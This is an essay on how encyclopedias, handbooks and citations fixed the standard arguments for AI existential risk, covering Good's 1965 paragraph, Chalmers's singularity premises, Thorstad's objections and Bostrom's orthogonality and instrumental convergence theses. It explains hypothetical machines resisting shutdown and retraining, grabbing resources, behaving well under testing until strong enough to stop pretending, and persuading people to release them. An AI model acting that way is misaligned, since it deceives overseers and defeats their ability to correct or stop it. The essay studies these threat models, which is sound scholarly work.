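# How Encyclopedias, Handbooks and Citations Fixed the Standard Arguments for AI Risk, 2010 to 2026

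## How reference works and citations make an argument standard

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Novelists and playwrights imagined machines taking over before computers existed, but academic philosophers wrote little about the danger until about 2010. People who discuss it now usually refer to work by one of three philosophers. David Chalmers argued in *The Singularity* (2010) that once machines reach human-level intelligence, far more intelligent machines will follow within decades unless something such as a war or a decision to stop prevents it. Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, argued in a 2012 paper and in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any final goal, and that very different goals would all give it reason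 to gather resources and avoid shutdown. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, set out six premises in 2021 for the claim that people will build capable, goal-directed systems, that some of these will seek power in ways nobody intended, and that humanity could lose control of its future as a result.

Many readers learn the arguments for AI risk from an encyclopedia entry, a handbook chapter or a passing reference in another paper, and never read the originals. These versions are nearly always shorter, so whoever wrote them had to choose what to keep. Over time, one wording can replace the others until people call it simply "the argument". We can trace how that happened through the surviving texts and their bibliographies.

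### Good's paragraph of 1965

All three arguments start from or react to a single paragraph by Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on German ciphers during the Second World War. Good gave talks on intelligent machines in October 1962 and January 1963 and finished revising the text in May 1964, according to his note, which the blog flyingpenguin reprints in *Good 1964*. The resulting paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), is mostly about the brain and how artificial neural circuitry might imitate groups of nerve cells.

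Good's famous paragraph defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design still better machines, and Good wrote that the result would unquestionably be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention humanity need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He added that it was curious how seldom anyone outside science fiction made this point.

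Good's condition that the machine be docile qualifies only the last step of his argument, that people could then stop inventing things. If the explosion follows from his definition at all, it follows whether or not the machine is docile. Ending the quotation at "ever make" therefore keeps all of Good's reasoning about growth but omits his one remark about control. The condition is also strange, because it relies on the machine to tell people how to control it rather than on people to work that out themselves. The filmmaker James Barrat pointed this out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book on AI risk.

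Good's 1965 paper opens with the hopeful claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. By 1998 he had changed his mind. In a biographical note for a computing award, which Barrat obtained from Good's former assistant, he wrote that he suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. The 1965 paragraph continued to circulate without that correction.

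### Putting an argument into premises

To check reasoning like Good's, philosophers often write it out as a *reconstruction*: a restatement of an argument as explicit premises and a conclusion, so that a reader can examine each step. Stephanie Gibbons and Justine Kingsbury teach the method in *Standard form* (2024), a chapter of an open textbook, with everyday examples. In one of them somebody remarks that university education was free for our parents' generation and asks, "Shouldn't it be free for us?" The speaker is making a claim in the form of a question, so the question becomes a statement:

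1. University education was free for our parents' generation.
2. Therefore, university education should be free for us.

Laid out like this, the argument obviously lacks a premise connecting what the parents received with what their children ought to receive. One candidate is that the state owes each generation whatever it gave the one before. The conclusion then follows, but the premise is easy to attack, since governments stop paying for things all the time, sometimes with good reason. A more careful speaker might have meant that people who studied for free should not charge the young for the same thing. That premise is harder to dismiss, and it turns the argument into a complaint about fairness between the people who set the fees and the people who pay them.

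The speaker's words fit either premise. In *Analysing practical argumentation*, a methodological chapter on policy arguments, Georg Brun and Gregor Betz (2016) say that reconstructing an argument involves creative choices, and they warn against thinking of it as uncovering a structure that was already there. The analyst must be accurate, which means producing a version that can be defended from the wording and context of the original. The analyst must also be charitable, which means presuming that the argument is a good one and so picking the stronger reading when two fit the text equally well. These demands can conflict with each other and with the aim of clarity, and Brun and Betz accept that several reconstructions of one text may then be plausible.

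Chalmers argued that stating the premises explicitly is useful even on a speculative subject, because it shows exactly what an opponent has to deny and what follows from denying it. Good's paragraph, for example, moves from what an ultraintelligent machine *could* design to what *would* then happen. Numbering the steps exposes the gap, because a machine able to build a better one might not do so, or people might prevent it. Commenting on the passage, Chalmers supplied the missing assumption that the sequence of ever more intelligent machines arises if each machine does what it is capable of.

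Later readers inherit the choices made in a reconstruction. If a reconstruction of Bostrom's argument leaves out one of his claims, critics who work from it will assess a slightly different argument from his.

### Encyclopedias, handbooks and survey journals

A *reference work* here means an encyclopedia entry, handbook chapter or survey article that summarises a debate for readers who do not know it. The rules for producing these works differ considerably on who writes, who checks and what happens when the debate changes, which affects how much one can infer from finding an argument in one of them.

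The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is probably the reference work that philosophers consult most. It is free and online, it began in 1995, and by the summer of 2023 it had nearly 1,800 entries. A member of its editorial board normally invites someone to write an entry, although a qualified scholar may propose a topic. Board members referee each new entry before it appears, as well as every substantive update. In *Guidelines and Policies for Entry Content*, the editors require a neutral survey that gives each position space in proportion to its place in the published literature, and they tell authors not to use an entry to showcase their own work.

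Two of the Stanford rules matter a good deal for AI risk. The first concerns length. Entries average about 12,000 words, excluding the bibliography, and the editors expect authors to revise them every four or five years without letting them grow each time, which may mean cutting discussions that are no longer central. Authors can add a title to the bibliography without using any of this space, but at each revision they have to decide whether a paragraph in the main text is still worth including. A paragraph is therefore much better evidence of an argument's standing than a listing in the bibliography. The second rule reserves the bibliography mainly for refereed publications and puts preprints and self-archived papers under a separate heading, "Other Internet Resources". Carlsmith's argument first appeared as a report outside the journals, so its original form would not have belonged in the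 main list, however many people were reading it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also archives its past editions. Its staff store a fixed copy of the whole work on the 21st of March, June, September and December, according to *How to Cite the SEP*. Each entry links to its archived versions, and the editors recommend citing one of these because a passage quoted from the live page might vanish at the next revision. Every archive comes with a list of changes. *New in this Archive* (2025), for the quarter that ended in March 2025, lists 14 new entries and 65 revised ones, and notes whether the author changed the main text, the bibliography or both. In six cases only the bibliography changed. A reader can thus compare two editions of an entry and find the sentences that the author cut, moved or left alone. The editors remark that other online encyclopedias often have no such archive,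 so the old text is lost when an entry changes.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy is also free, and it depends more on authors coming forward. According to its *Submissions* page, a prospective author writes to the editors with credentials and a proposed title, and has less than a year to deliver 8,000 to 15,000 words. Specialists review the article blind. The subject editor then decides whether to accept it, with final approval from the general editors, and looks especially at accuracy, fairness to rival positions and clarity for non-specialist students and teachers. Authors have no fixed timetable for updates, and an old formulation may survive for years because nobody has gone back to it.

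Handbooks and companions are printed books whose editors choose the topics and ask a specialist to write a chapter on each. In the series note in *A Companion to Public Philosophy*, the publisher describes the Blackwell Companions as student reference works by leading philosophers, suitable as the basis for a course. A chapter stays the same unless the publisher brings out a second edition. An editor is free to ask the inventor of an argument to summarise it, whereas under the Stanford rules authors should refer to their own work sparingly.

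Survey journals fall between the handbook and the ordinary research journal. Philosophy Compass, the best known, is an online journal of peer-reviewed survey articles meant as a starting point for researchers, teachers and students. Its authors have more freedom than encyclopedists. According to the journal's description, as reproduced by the German bookseller Schweitzer Online, they are encouraged to present their "unique vision" of the research, and "controversy is not discouraged". A survey article can therefore be a good guide to a debate while also taking part in it.

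Students use all these works to get started on a subject. The Stanford editors say that an entry should enable an advanced undergraduate with no special knowledge to read the main literature with understanding. Scholars use them too, particularly when writing a paragraph on a debate outside their specialism. They can learn from an entry which names to mention, and this is one way in which a work becomes a *standard citation*, the work that authors name, often without restating it, when they mention an argument.

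### Three signs that a formulation is standard

Here, a formulation of an argument counts as standard when reference works quote it or lay it out, other writers cite it without restating it, and it survives revision. These signs can occur separately, and each can mislead.

Quotation in a reference work is the easiest sign of a standard argument to find, but how much it proves depends on how settled the field was when the author wrote. Stanford authors are supposed to reflect the balance of the literature, but Vincent Müller, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, warned that the field was too young for that. There were few established issues and no authoritative overviews, so he had to propose "an ordering where little order exists". In that position, an encyclopedist's selection of arguments helps to make them standard. If later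 authors took their list of arguments from Müller, their agreement with him adds little independent evidence.

Citing an argument without restating it is stronger evidence that it has become standard, because it shows that the writer expects readers to know the argument already or to accept the reference as enough. Müller did this with Chalmers's 2010 paper, which he called "a common version" of the argument for a singularity. He described its central idea in a sentence, without giving the premises. But such citations don't show which version of an argument the writer has in mind. A bare reference to *Superintelligence* could mean any of several arguments in the book, and the writer could have copied it from another bibliography without reading any of them.

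Survival is the hardest sign to check, because there is little to check it against except the Stanford archive and the occasional second edition of a handbook. A paragraph may stay the same for five years because its author reread it and was satisfied, or because the author never reread it. Survival is therefore the strongest evidence when the text around the paragraph changed and the paragraph did not.

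Good's paragraph easily meets the test of quotation, since Barrat wrote that discussions of AI and the singularity rarely leave it out. But he also found that writers almost always drop the paper's opening sentence about survival, and often the condition that the machine be docile. Chalmers opened his paper with the paragraph but stopped just before the condition, as did the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, in its *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*. Both were explaining what an intelligence explosion is, and the shorter quotation is enough for that. Both also took the risk seriously. Chalmers named the end of the human race among the possible outcomes and spent part of his paper on how to secure a good one. Müller's Stanford entry includes the condition, so a student who first reads Good there learns that he worried about control, which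 Chalmers's opening quotation doesn't show.

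## 2010 to 2012: Chalmers puts the singularity argument into premises

David Chalmers, a philosopher known mainly for his work on consciousness, first thought about machines that design better machines as a graduate student in Douglas Hofstadter's AI laboratory in the early 1990s. He returned to the subject when he was invited to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York, and he expanded the talk into *The Singularity*, a 59-page paper in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Chalmers thought it a shame that academics had mostly left the idea to internet forums, popular books and workshops outside the universities. In a reply to commentators two years later, he acknowledged that others had discussed the main themes before him, often without much rigour. He had wanted to put the discussion "on a somewhat clearer and more rigorous analytic footing" and to bring it to philosophers and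 scientists who might have something to add.

Chalmers uses "singularity" to mean Good's intelligence explosion. Other writers use the word for any technological change too fast to predict, or for a literal point at which speed and intelligence become infinite. Chalmers also distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, and either could happen without the other. In a speed explosion, faster computers shorten the time it takes to design even faster ones.

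### The definitions and the premises

*AI*, in the sense Chalmers gives it, is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, so a chess program does not qualify. *AI+* is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. *AI++*, which he also calls superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. Before long, absent defeaters, there will be AI.
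2. If there is AI, then soon after, absent defeaters, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, then soon after, absent defeaters, there will be AI++.
4. Therefore, before too long, absent defeaters, there will be AI++.

He calls the first three lines the equivalence, extension and amplification premises. The conclusion follows from them by simple logic.

Chalmers deliberately kept the argument's phrases about time loose. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so "before too long" also means roughly within centuries. Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers thought software was a bigger obstacle than computing power. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

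"Absent defeaters" means roughly "if nothing gets in the way", but Chalmers counts as a defeater only something that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using an ability they have to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war would be one, and so would a decision by governments, or by the machines, to stop. If human-level machines could not design anything better than themselves, that would make a premise false rather than count as a defeater. Without this restriction, the argument would be trivially true. Chalmers thought a lack of will was the most likely defeater. But when he discussed the subject with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not try to prevent such research, because that would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first.

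### Reaching human level, and passing it

Chalmers gives two arguments for the equivalence premise. One is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it (simulate its inner workings closely enough to reproduce its approximate behaviour), and that the emulation would be AI. Some philosophers, including John Searle, reply that an emulation might behave intelligently without understanding anything. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, since a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary computer can reproduce. Chalmers answers that engineers could then build an artificial system that uses those processes too. He leaves one objection open, that some nonphysical part of the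 mind affects behaviour in ways nobody could copy, but he thinks the evidence is against it.

The other argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. In the discussion that followed, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that we would find ourselves on a planet where evolution had produced intelligence even if that had required extraordinary luck, so we can infer little from our existence about how hard intelligence is to produce. Chalmers still thought the argument worth taking seriously, but he gave it a secondary role and rested the premise mainly on emulation.

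For the extension premise, Chalmers relies on an "extendible method", one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not obviously extendible; he points out that improving how people conceive would not make their children more intelligent. Brain emulation is not clearly extendible either, since beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a human brain is no more intelligent than the original. This is a problem for his argument because emulation is his main reason for expecting human-level AI. He answers that emulated brains, running on fast hardware or in large clusters, would help researchers find an extendible method. He counts machine learning and artificial evolution as extendible. Companies now build their AI systems by machine learning, so the problem matters much less than it did in 2010.

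### Repeated design and the proportionality thesis

The amplification premise is Good's reasoning with the steps spelled out. Chalmers supposes that a designer, human or artificial, builds a first machine more intelligent than itself, and he uses the difference in their intelligence as the unit of progress. Each later machine in the series must exceed its own designer by at least that much. If every machine can build the next one, and nothing stops it, the machines eventually exceed any chosen level of intelligence, including AI++.

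Whether every machine can build the next depends on what he calls the *proportionality thesis*, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He describes the alternative as well: a 10 per cent gain that leads only to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Suppose that human designers score 100 on some measure of intelligence and the first machine to surpass them scores 110. The two cases then develop like this:

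| Generation | Every gain is 10 per cent | Each gain is half the one before |
|---|---|---|
| Human designers | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133 | 118.4 |
| 5 | 161 | 120.6 |
| 10 | 259 | 121.3 |
| 49 | 10,672 | 121.4 |

If AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence, the multiple Chalmers uses for illustration, machines that improve by 10 per cent each generation reach it in the 49th generation. If the gain starts at 10 per cent and halves each generation, they never exceed about 1.21 times human intelligence.

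In both columns every machine builds a better one, so Good's observation that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines is true in both. An explosion also requires that the gains not shrink. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected in 2012 that a series of shrinking improvements reaches a limit, and Chalmers replied that his definitions already rule out such a series. In the right-hand column the second machine improves on the first by only 5.5 points, which is too little for it to count as the next in the series. McDermott's objection is therefore to the claim that a next machine will come, and so to the proportionality thesis.

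Chalmers says the thesis only needs to hold within one class of systems for about a hundred generations. His positive evidence for it is thin. He notes that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. He therefore suggests that a 10 per cent gain might well lead to a gain of more than 10 per cent in the next generation. Even if returns diminished, he argues, a modest gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the same effects.

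Chalmers restates the argument for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single measurable thing. This version requires only an ability, such as programming skill, that improves the capacity to create systems with more of the same ability, and a link between it and the abilities people care about, such as doing science or waging war. Growth in the first ability would then lead to growth in the others. Chalmers regards the strength of the link as an open question.

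### Where the danger comes in

The conclusion is that AI++ will come, which would be true whether it cured every disease or killed everyone. Chalmers expressly declines to settle whether an intelligence explosion would be good or bad. He discusses risk after the argument, when he turns to the separate question of how people could improve the chances of a good outcome.

Much of his answer concerns the machines' values, meaning their goals, desires and preferences. If AI+ comes from enhancing or emulating human brains, it will probably start with something like human values. Otherwise its designers have to supply them, and Chalmers notes that designers do not directly control the final result when a machine acquires its abilities through learning or evolution. If a powerful AI+ or AI++ ever has the wrong values, he writes, we can expect disaster. If a system values scientific progress and is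 merely indifferent to human existence, not hostile to it, people still cannot expect to survive in the long run.

Chalmers also suggests keeping early systems inside a simulated world while researchers study them. He does not expect this to contain a superintelligence, because a machine has to affect us to be useful, and one that understood human psychology could persuade people to release it.

This worry about values assumes that a machine can be highly intelligent and still want almost anything. Chalmers traces that assumption to David Hume, who held that reason does not dictate what we value. Immanuel Kant thought that it does, and that a fully rational being would also be moral. If Kant was right, and if intelligence brings rationality with it, an intelligence explosion would also bring a "morality explosion", and the resulting AI++ would presumably be benign. It would also be harder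 to control, since it might reject its makers' values as irrational. This argument could fail if intelligence does not bring rationality with it, or if Kant meant a kind of rationality that already includes morality. Chalmers leans towards Hume but says he cannot be certain.

To conclude that superintelligence will be catastrophic, Chalmers's argument would need at least two further premises: that the first superintelligent machines will probably have values incompatible with human survival, and that nobody will be able to stop them. Chalmers discusses both possibilities, but he doesn't set them out as numbered steps or say how likely they are. The nearest he comes to a list in this part of the paper is a footnote of seven maxims, among them "Go slow". Anyone who cites him for the claim that superintelligence will be disastrous is therefore relying on a looser discussion of what might go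 wrong, not on the four explicit lines in which he argues that it is coming.

### The symposium of 2012

At the end of the 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson, Chalmers and Uziel Awret agreed that the paper would suit a special issue of the journal, and the responses filled two. Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, announced more than 20 solicited commentaries. In his reply, Chalmers counted 26 articles, nine of them by academic philosophers and eight by AI researchers, with an economist, a physicist and a psychiatrist among the rest. He estimated that about four authors wholeheartedly thought a singularity likely, another eleven or so were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and about seven rejected the idea.

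Chalmers had hoped that stating the premises would force sceptics to say which ones they denied. This worked in part, but he wrote that only three of the seven firm sceptics engaged with the arguments in detail. He called it a "mild disappointment" that nobody focused on the proportionality thesis, since he thought the whole argument might depend on it. The complaint is a little unfair to the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, who, according to Awret's summary, argued that more intelligence might bring diminishing returns in the ability to design.

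When Chalmers spoke at Berkeley, a teacher in the audience tested the thesis with an analogy. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher, better at teaching than anyone alive, could train even better teachers, who could train better ones still, leading to a "teaching explosion". Hardly anyone would believe this, and Chalmers suggested two reasons it might not happen. Perhaps nobody could produce a superteacher to begin with, and a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not have pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching. A defender of the original argument has to explain why designing AI is different. One difference is that a designer can change the machine, while a teacher is limited by pupils' human brains.

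Awret's introduction is also an early summary of the argument for new readers. He gives the three premises and the conclusion accurately, with their qualifiers. Like Chalmers, he ends his quotation of Good's paragraph before the condition that the machine be docile. He compares the gap between AI++ and humans to the gap between humans and ants, where Chalmers had used a mouse. The argument works equally well with either animal, but the change shows how easily details shift, even when Chalmers himself was helping with the issue.

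The second edition of *Science Fiction and Philosophy*, an anthology for students, reprinted Chalmers's paper. *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang 2018), a technical paper on programs that rewrite themselves, cites the reprint, with the anthology's page numbers and the journal's year. A count of references to the journal article alone may therefore miss readers who found the argument in the anthology.

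### Thorstad's objection

David Thorstad, a philosopher who began the work at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute and is now at Vanderbilt University, examined the proportionality thesis more closely. In the abstract of the version he first circulated, Thorstad (2022) called the growth assumptions behind the singularity "implausible". The journal version, *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024), calls them "undersupported", which leaves it to defenders to produce better evidence. Authors now cite Chalmers and Thorstad together. One sentence in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) cites Chalmers for the argument and Thorstad, among others, for the doubts.

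Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence. He denies that we have good reason to expect them to keep improving rapidly until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than us. Ideas get harder to find, he says, because researchers find the easy ones first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and less than one in the 2000s. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip between 1971 and 2014, but only by spending far more on research, as its productivity fell eighteenfold. An artificial researcher would face the same difficulty, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

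Thorstad's other main worry is bottlenecks. If a better method eliminates nine hours of a ten-hour job, the remaining hour limits the speedup to a factor of ten. Self-improving AI would have to speed up everything it depends on, including experiments, chip factory construction and energy supply. He also doubts that more computing power gives proportionately more intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

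Thorstad then returns to the Turing example, which is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy improvements had not yet been made. It gives only one point on a curve, and the proportionality thesis is about the whole curve. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer.

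This seems right as a criticism of Chalmers's evidence, but Thorstad is disputing a stronger claim than Chalmers's conclusion. He means accelerating growth, as in Bostrom's model, where intelligence doubles in seven and a half months and approaches infinity at eighteen. Chalmers allows decades for the step from AI+ to AI++, and steady growth of just under 10 per cent a year would give a hundredfold increase in fifty years. Objections to explosive growth therefore don't refute his version. Diminishing returns still threaten it, because they would slow steady growth too.

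### The answer from automated research

The best reply available is that, although ideas get harder to find, the number of researchers may grow faster than the difficulty does. A discovery in drug research or chipmaking does not create more scientists. But if AI systems do the research, a better or cheaper system amounts to a larger research staff, which can then work on the next improvement.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, express this in terms of *r*, the returns to research effort. Roughly, *r* is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort put into it doubles. If *r* is below 1, progress fades even when AI does all the research. If it is exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate, like the steady column in the table, and above 1 it speeds up. They report Ho and Whitfill's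 estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9, based on historical data from three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation, and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half.

These estimates improve on the Turing example in two ways. They come from records of research over time, so they already include the growing difficulty of finding ideas. They also concern research productivity directly, so nobody has to assume that intelligence and design ability go together. Chalmers had left room for this kind of argument when he restated his own without intelligence, and here the ability that improves itself is skill at AI research. The value of *r* does not settle how far gains in software efficiency would take a system towards a gap like the one between a human and a mouse.

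The answer on bottlenecks is much weaker. Researchers need computing power to run experiments, so extra AI researchers add little if they only wait for the same machines. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, investigated this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one of their models, research labour can replace computing power, which would allow an intelligence explosion. In the other, which accounts for how large the leading models have become, the two work only in combination. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and say that settling the question would require better data from the companies. They also have no direct evidence on how much long training runs, which can take three months or more, would slow progress.

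Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025) gives a more direct philosophical reply to Thorstad. It distinguishes strong and weak versions of the hypothesis and argues that the weak one is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. In its mathematical model, doubling the computing power available to AI researchers is equivalent to doubling the number of researchers. A reader of the online announcement objected that copies of an AI system are identical, whereas each new human researcher brings different ideas and training. The reply was that copies can work on different problems and retrain, while a company that keeps hiring has to take less and less talented people. The reader granted that a few copies of one researcher might raise output roughly in proportion, but expected diminishing returns after that because the copies would share the same blind spots;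 only experience can show how large that effect is.

Economists have reached a similar result. In the model in *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), automating research tasks offsets diminishing returns and lets progress in one field spill over into others. These replies are not fully independent, because Tom Davidson co-wrote this paper, *Rebooting the Singularity* and the article by Chan and colleagues.

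The evaluation organisation METR spent eleven weeks examining AI research inside Anthropic. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, though the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check much of the reasoning.

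Thorstad could make the same objection to METR's measurement that he made to Turing, that it covers only one stretch of the curve. METR's evidence is much better, since it measured a rate of improvement and looked for what might slow it down, but it comes from a period in which people still direct the research. The estimates of *r* apply once AI does all the research. In September 2026 Chan and colleagues judged that the gains from automation had not yet reached the level needed to set off an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems were probably getting close.

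## 2012 to 2014: Bostrom's two theses and the first handbook chapter

In the short paper *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) asked what superintelligent machines would want, a question Chalmers had left out of his premises. He named and defended the orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) reused much of this material in one of fifteen chapters and argued at length that people might be unable to stop such a machine.

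### Almost any goal

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means. The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that, in principle, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where every point is a possible agent. One such agent is a superintelligence that cares only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

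Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would rather suffer agony on a Tuesday than the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom can accept that, because the man could still be intelligent by his definition if he were extremely good at arranging for all his suffering to fall on Tuesdays.

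Bostrom treats morality in the same way. Even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully understands them will act on them, a machine might be superb at planning and still lack whatever it takes to understand them. Chalmers had left open whether Hume or Kant was right about reason and values, and Bostrom's definition of intelligence lets him do the same. This makes the thesis easier to defend, although Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon later objected that a machine capable of an intelligence explosion would need a broader kind of intelligence than the one Bostrom defines.

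Even if the orthogonality thesis is true, it only establishes a possibility. If we know only that a bag can hold balls of any colour, we can't predict which colour someone will take out, especially if they can look first. Bostrom says in a footnote that nearly every combination of intelligence and goal is logically possible, but that this doesn't mean it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence a particular goal.

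Bostrom argues that bad goals are likely, and not only possible, because simple goals, such as calculating the digits of pi, are easier to build into a machine than human values are. In the conclusion of the 2012 paper he wrote that this was "probably technically easier". When he reused the sentence in the book, he changed it to "in fact technically a lot easier", and added that without a special effort the first superintelligence might have some random or very simple goal. The claim is plausible if programmers write the goal by hand, since the digits of pi are easy to define and human welfare is not. It is much less clear for systems that acquire their aims through training, because nobody has to define the goal in advance.

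### Similar means: the case of a theorem prover

The *instrumental convergence thesis* is the claim that certain things are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom credits the idea to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who wrote in 2008 about the "basic drives" of advanced AI. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. He points out that most people have an instrumental reason to file their tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

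A machine whose only final goal is to prove as many theorems as possible would have a reason to adopt each of the five kinds of subgoal that Bostrom lists. He also describes circumstances in which these reasons would weaken or disappear.

| Subgoal | Why the theorem prover would adopt it | When the reason weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | A machine that is switched off proves nothing | A copy with the same goal will carry on the work |
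| Keeping its final goal | If the staff retrain it to write poetry, it will stop proving theorems | Others will help it only if it adopts a goal they trust |
| Improving its own intelligence | A better mathematician proves more | It can get reliable expert advice more cheaply |
| Better technology | Faster algorithms and chips mean more proofs | Developing the technology costs more than it brings in |
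| Acquiring resources | More computers can search for more proofs | It lacks the technology to use them, or rivals already own them |

The machine can have these reasons without fearing death or wanting power. Bostrom thinks that for software, keeping its goal is in a sense more fundamental than survival, because a program can copy itself or move to another computer, and any copy with the same goal can carry on proving theorems.

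A machine with a more modest goal could also keep acquiring resources after achieving it. Bostrom argues that a machine that has to make exactly 32 paperclips could do so to check that there really were 32 and that all of them met the specification. A machine that only has to prove one theorem could likewise check its proof again and again on ever more computers. Each check would be worth less than the one before, but the machine would continue as long as it had nothing better to do and saw no downside to using more resources. If it gave even a little weight to saving electricity, it would eventually stop.

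The machine will help the mathematicians as long as that is the best way to prove theorems. Bostrom's paper ends with a warning about relying on this. A machine whose goal was to calculate digits of pi would destroy humanity if it expected to calculate more digits that way than by cooperating. The paper does not argue that a machine is likely to be in that position.

### How *Superintelligence* assembles the case

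Most of the book's first eight chapters are about how that could happen. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Once a machine reaches human-level intelligence, it will probably become superintelligent quickly. (Missing from the 2012 paper.)
2. The first superintelligence could therefore get far enough ahead of everyone else to control the world. (The 2012 paper mentions this possibility in passing, without arguing for it.)
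3. Its final goals could be almost anything and, without a special effort, might well have nothing to do with human welfare. (In the 2012 paper.)
4. For a very wide range of goals, it would have reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove threats. Human beings contain useful atoms, depend on resources the machine could use, and might be a threat. (Mostly in the 2012 paper.)
5. Testing might not reveal the danger, because a machine with bad goals would behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending. (Missing from the 2012 paper.)
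6. Therefore, a plausible default outcome of creating superintelligence is existential catastrophe. (The 2012 paper refers only to "potential dangers".)

When Bostrom summarizes the argument at the start of chapter 8, he mentions only steps 2, 3 and 4. Step 1 supports step 2, and step 5 answers an objection.

For the first step, Bostrom calls the transition from human-level to superintelligent machines a "takeoff". A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He says the rate of improvement equals the skilled effort put into improving the machine, divided by how hard the machine is to improve. At first the effort comes from people. Later the machine contributes more than they do, and each improvement then adds to the effort.

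Bostrom illustrates this with a simple model, whose growth rate Thorstad found implausible. Let *c* be the effort from outside and *I* the machine's intelligence, and suppose the machine gets easier to improve in exact proportion to its intelligence. The rate of improvement is then (*c* + *I*) × *I*. When the machine contributes as much as everyone else, *I* equals *c*, and doubling *I* from there triples the rate. If the machine instead stays equally hard to improve and does all the work itself, growth is only exponential. The speed of the takeoff therefore depends on whether improvement gets easier or harder. Bostrom expects it to be fairly easy around human level, partly because a machine could use more hardware and read the contents of the internet. He concedes that nobody knows how hard the software would be to improve, and that a slow takeoff remains possible.

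The second step introduces a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for complete world domination. Bostrom looks at six military and space technologies, including the atomic bomb and the first human spaceflight, and finds that the second country caught up between one month and five years after the first. A takeoff lasting a few days would be over before a rival even one month behind had started its own.

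A moderate takeoff could have the same result. Suppose a project needs nine months to reach the point where the machine does most of the improving, then three more months of rapid progress to finish. If one project starts six months before its nearest rival, the rival will still be three months short of that point when the leader finishes. Bostrom thinks the leader could then disable its competitors.

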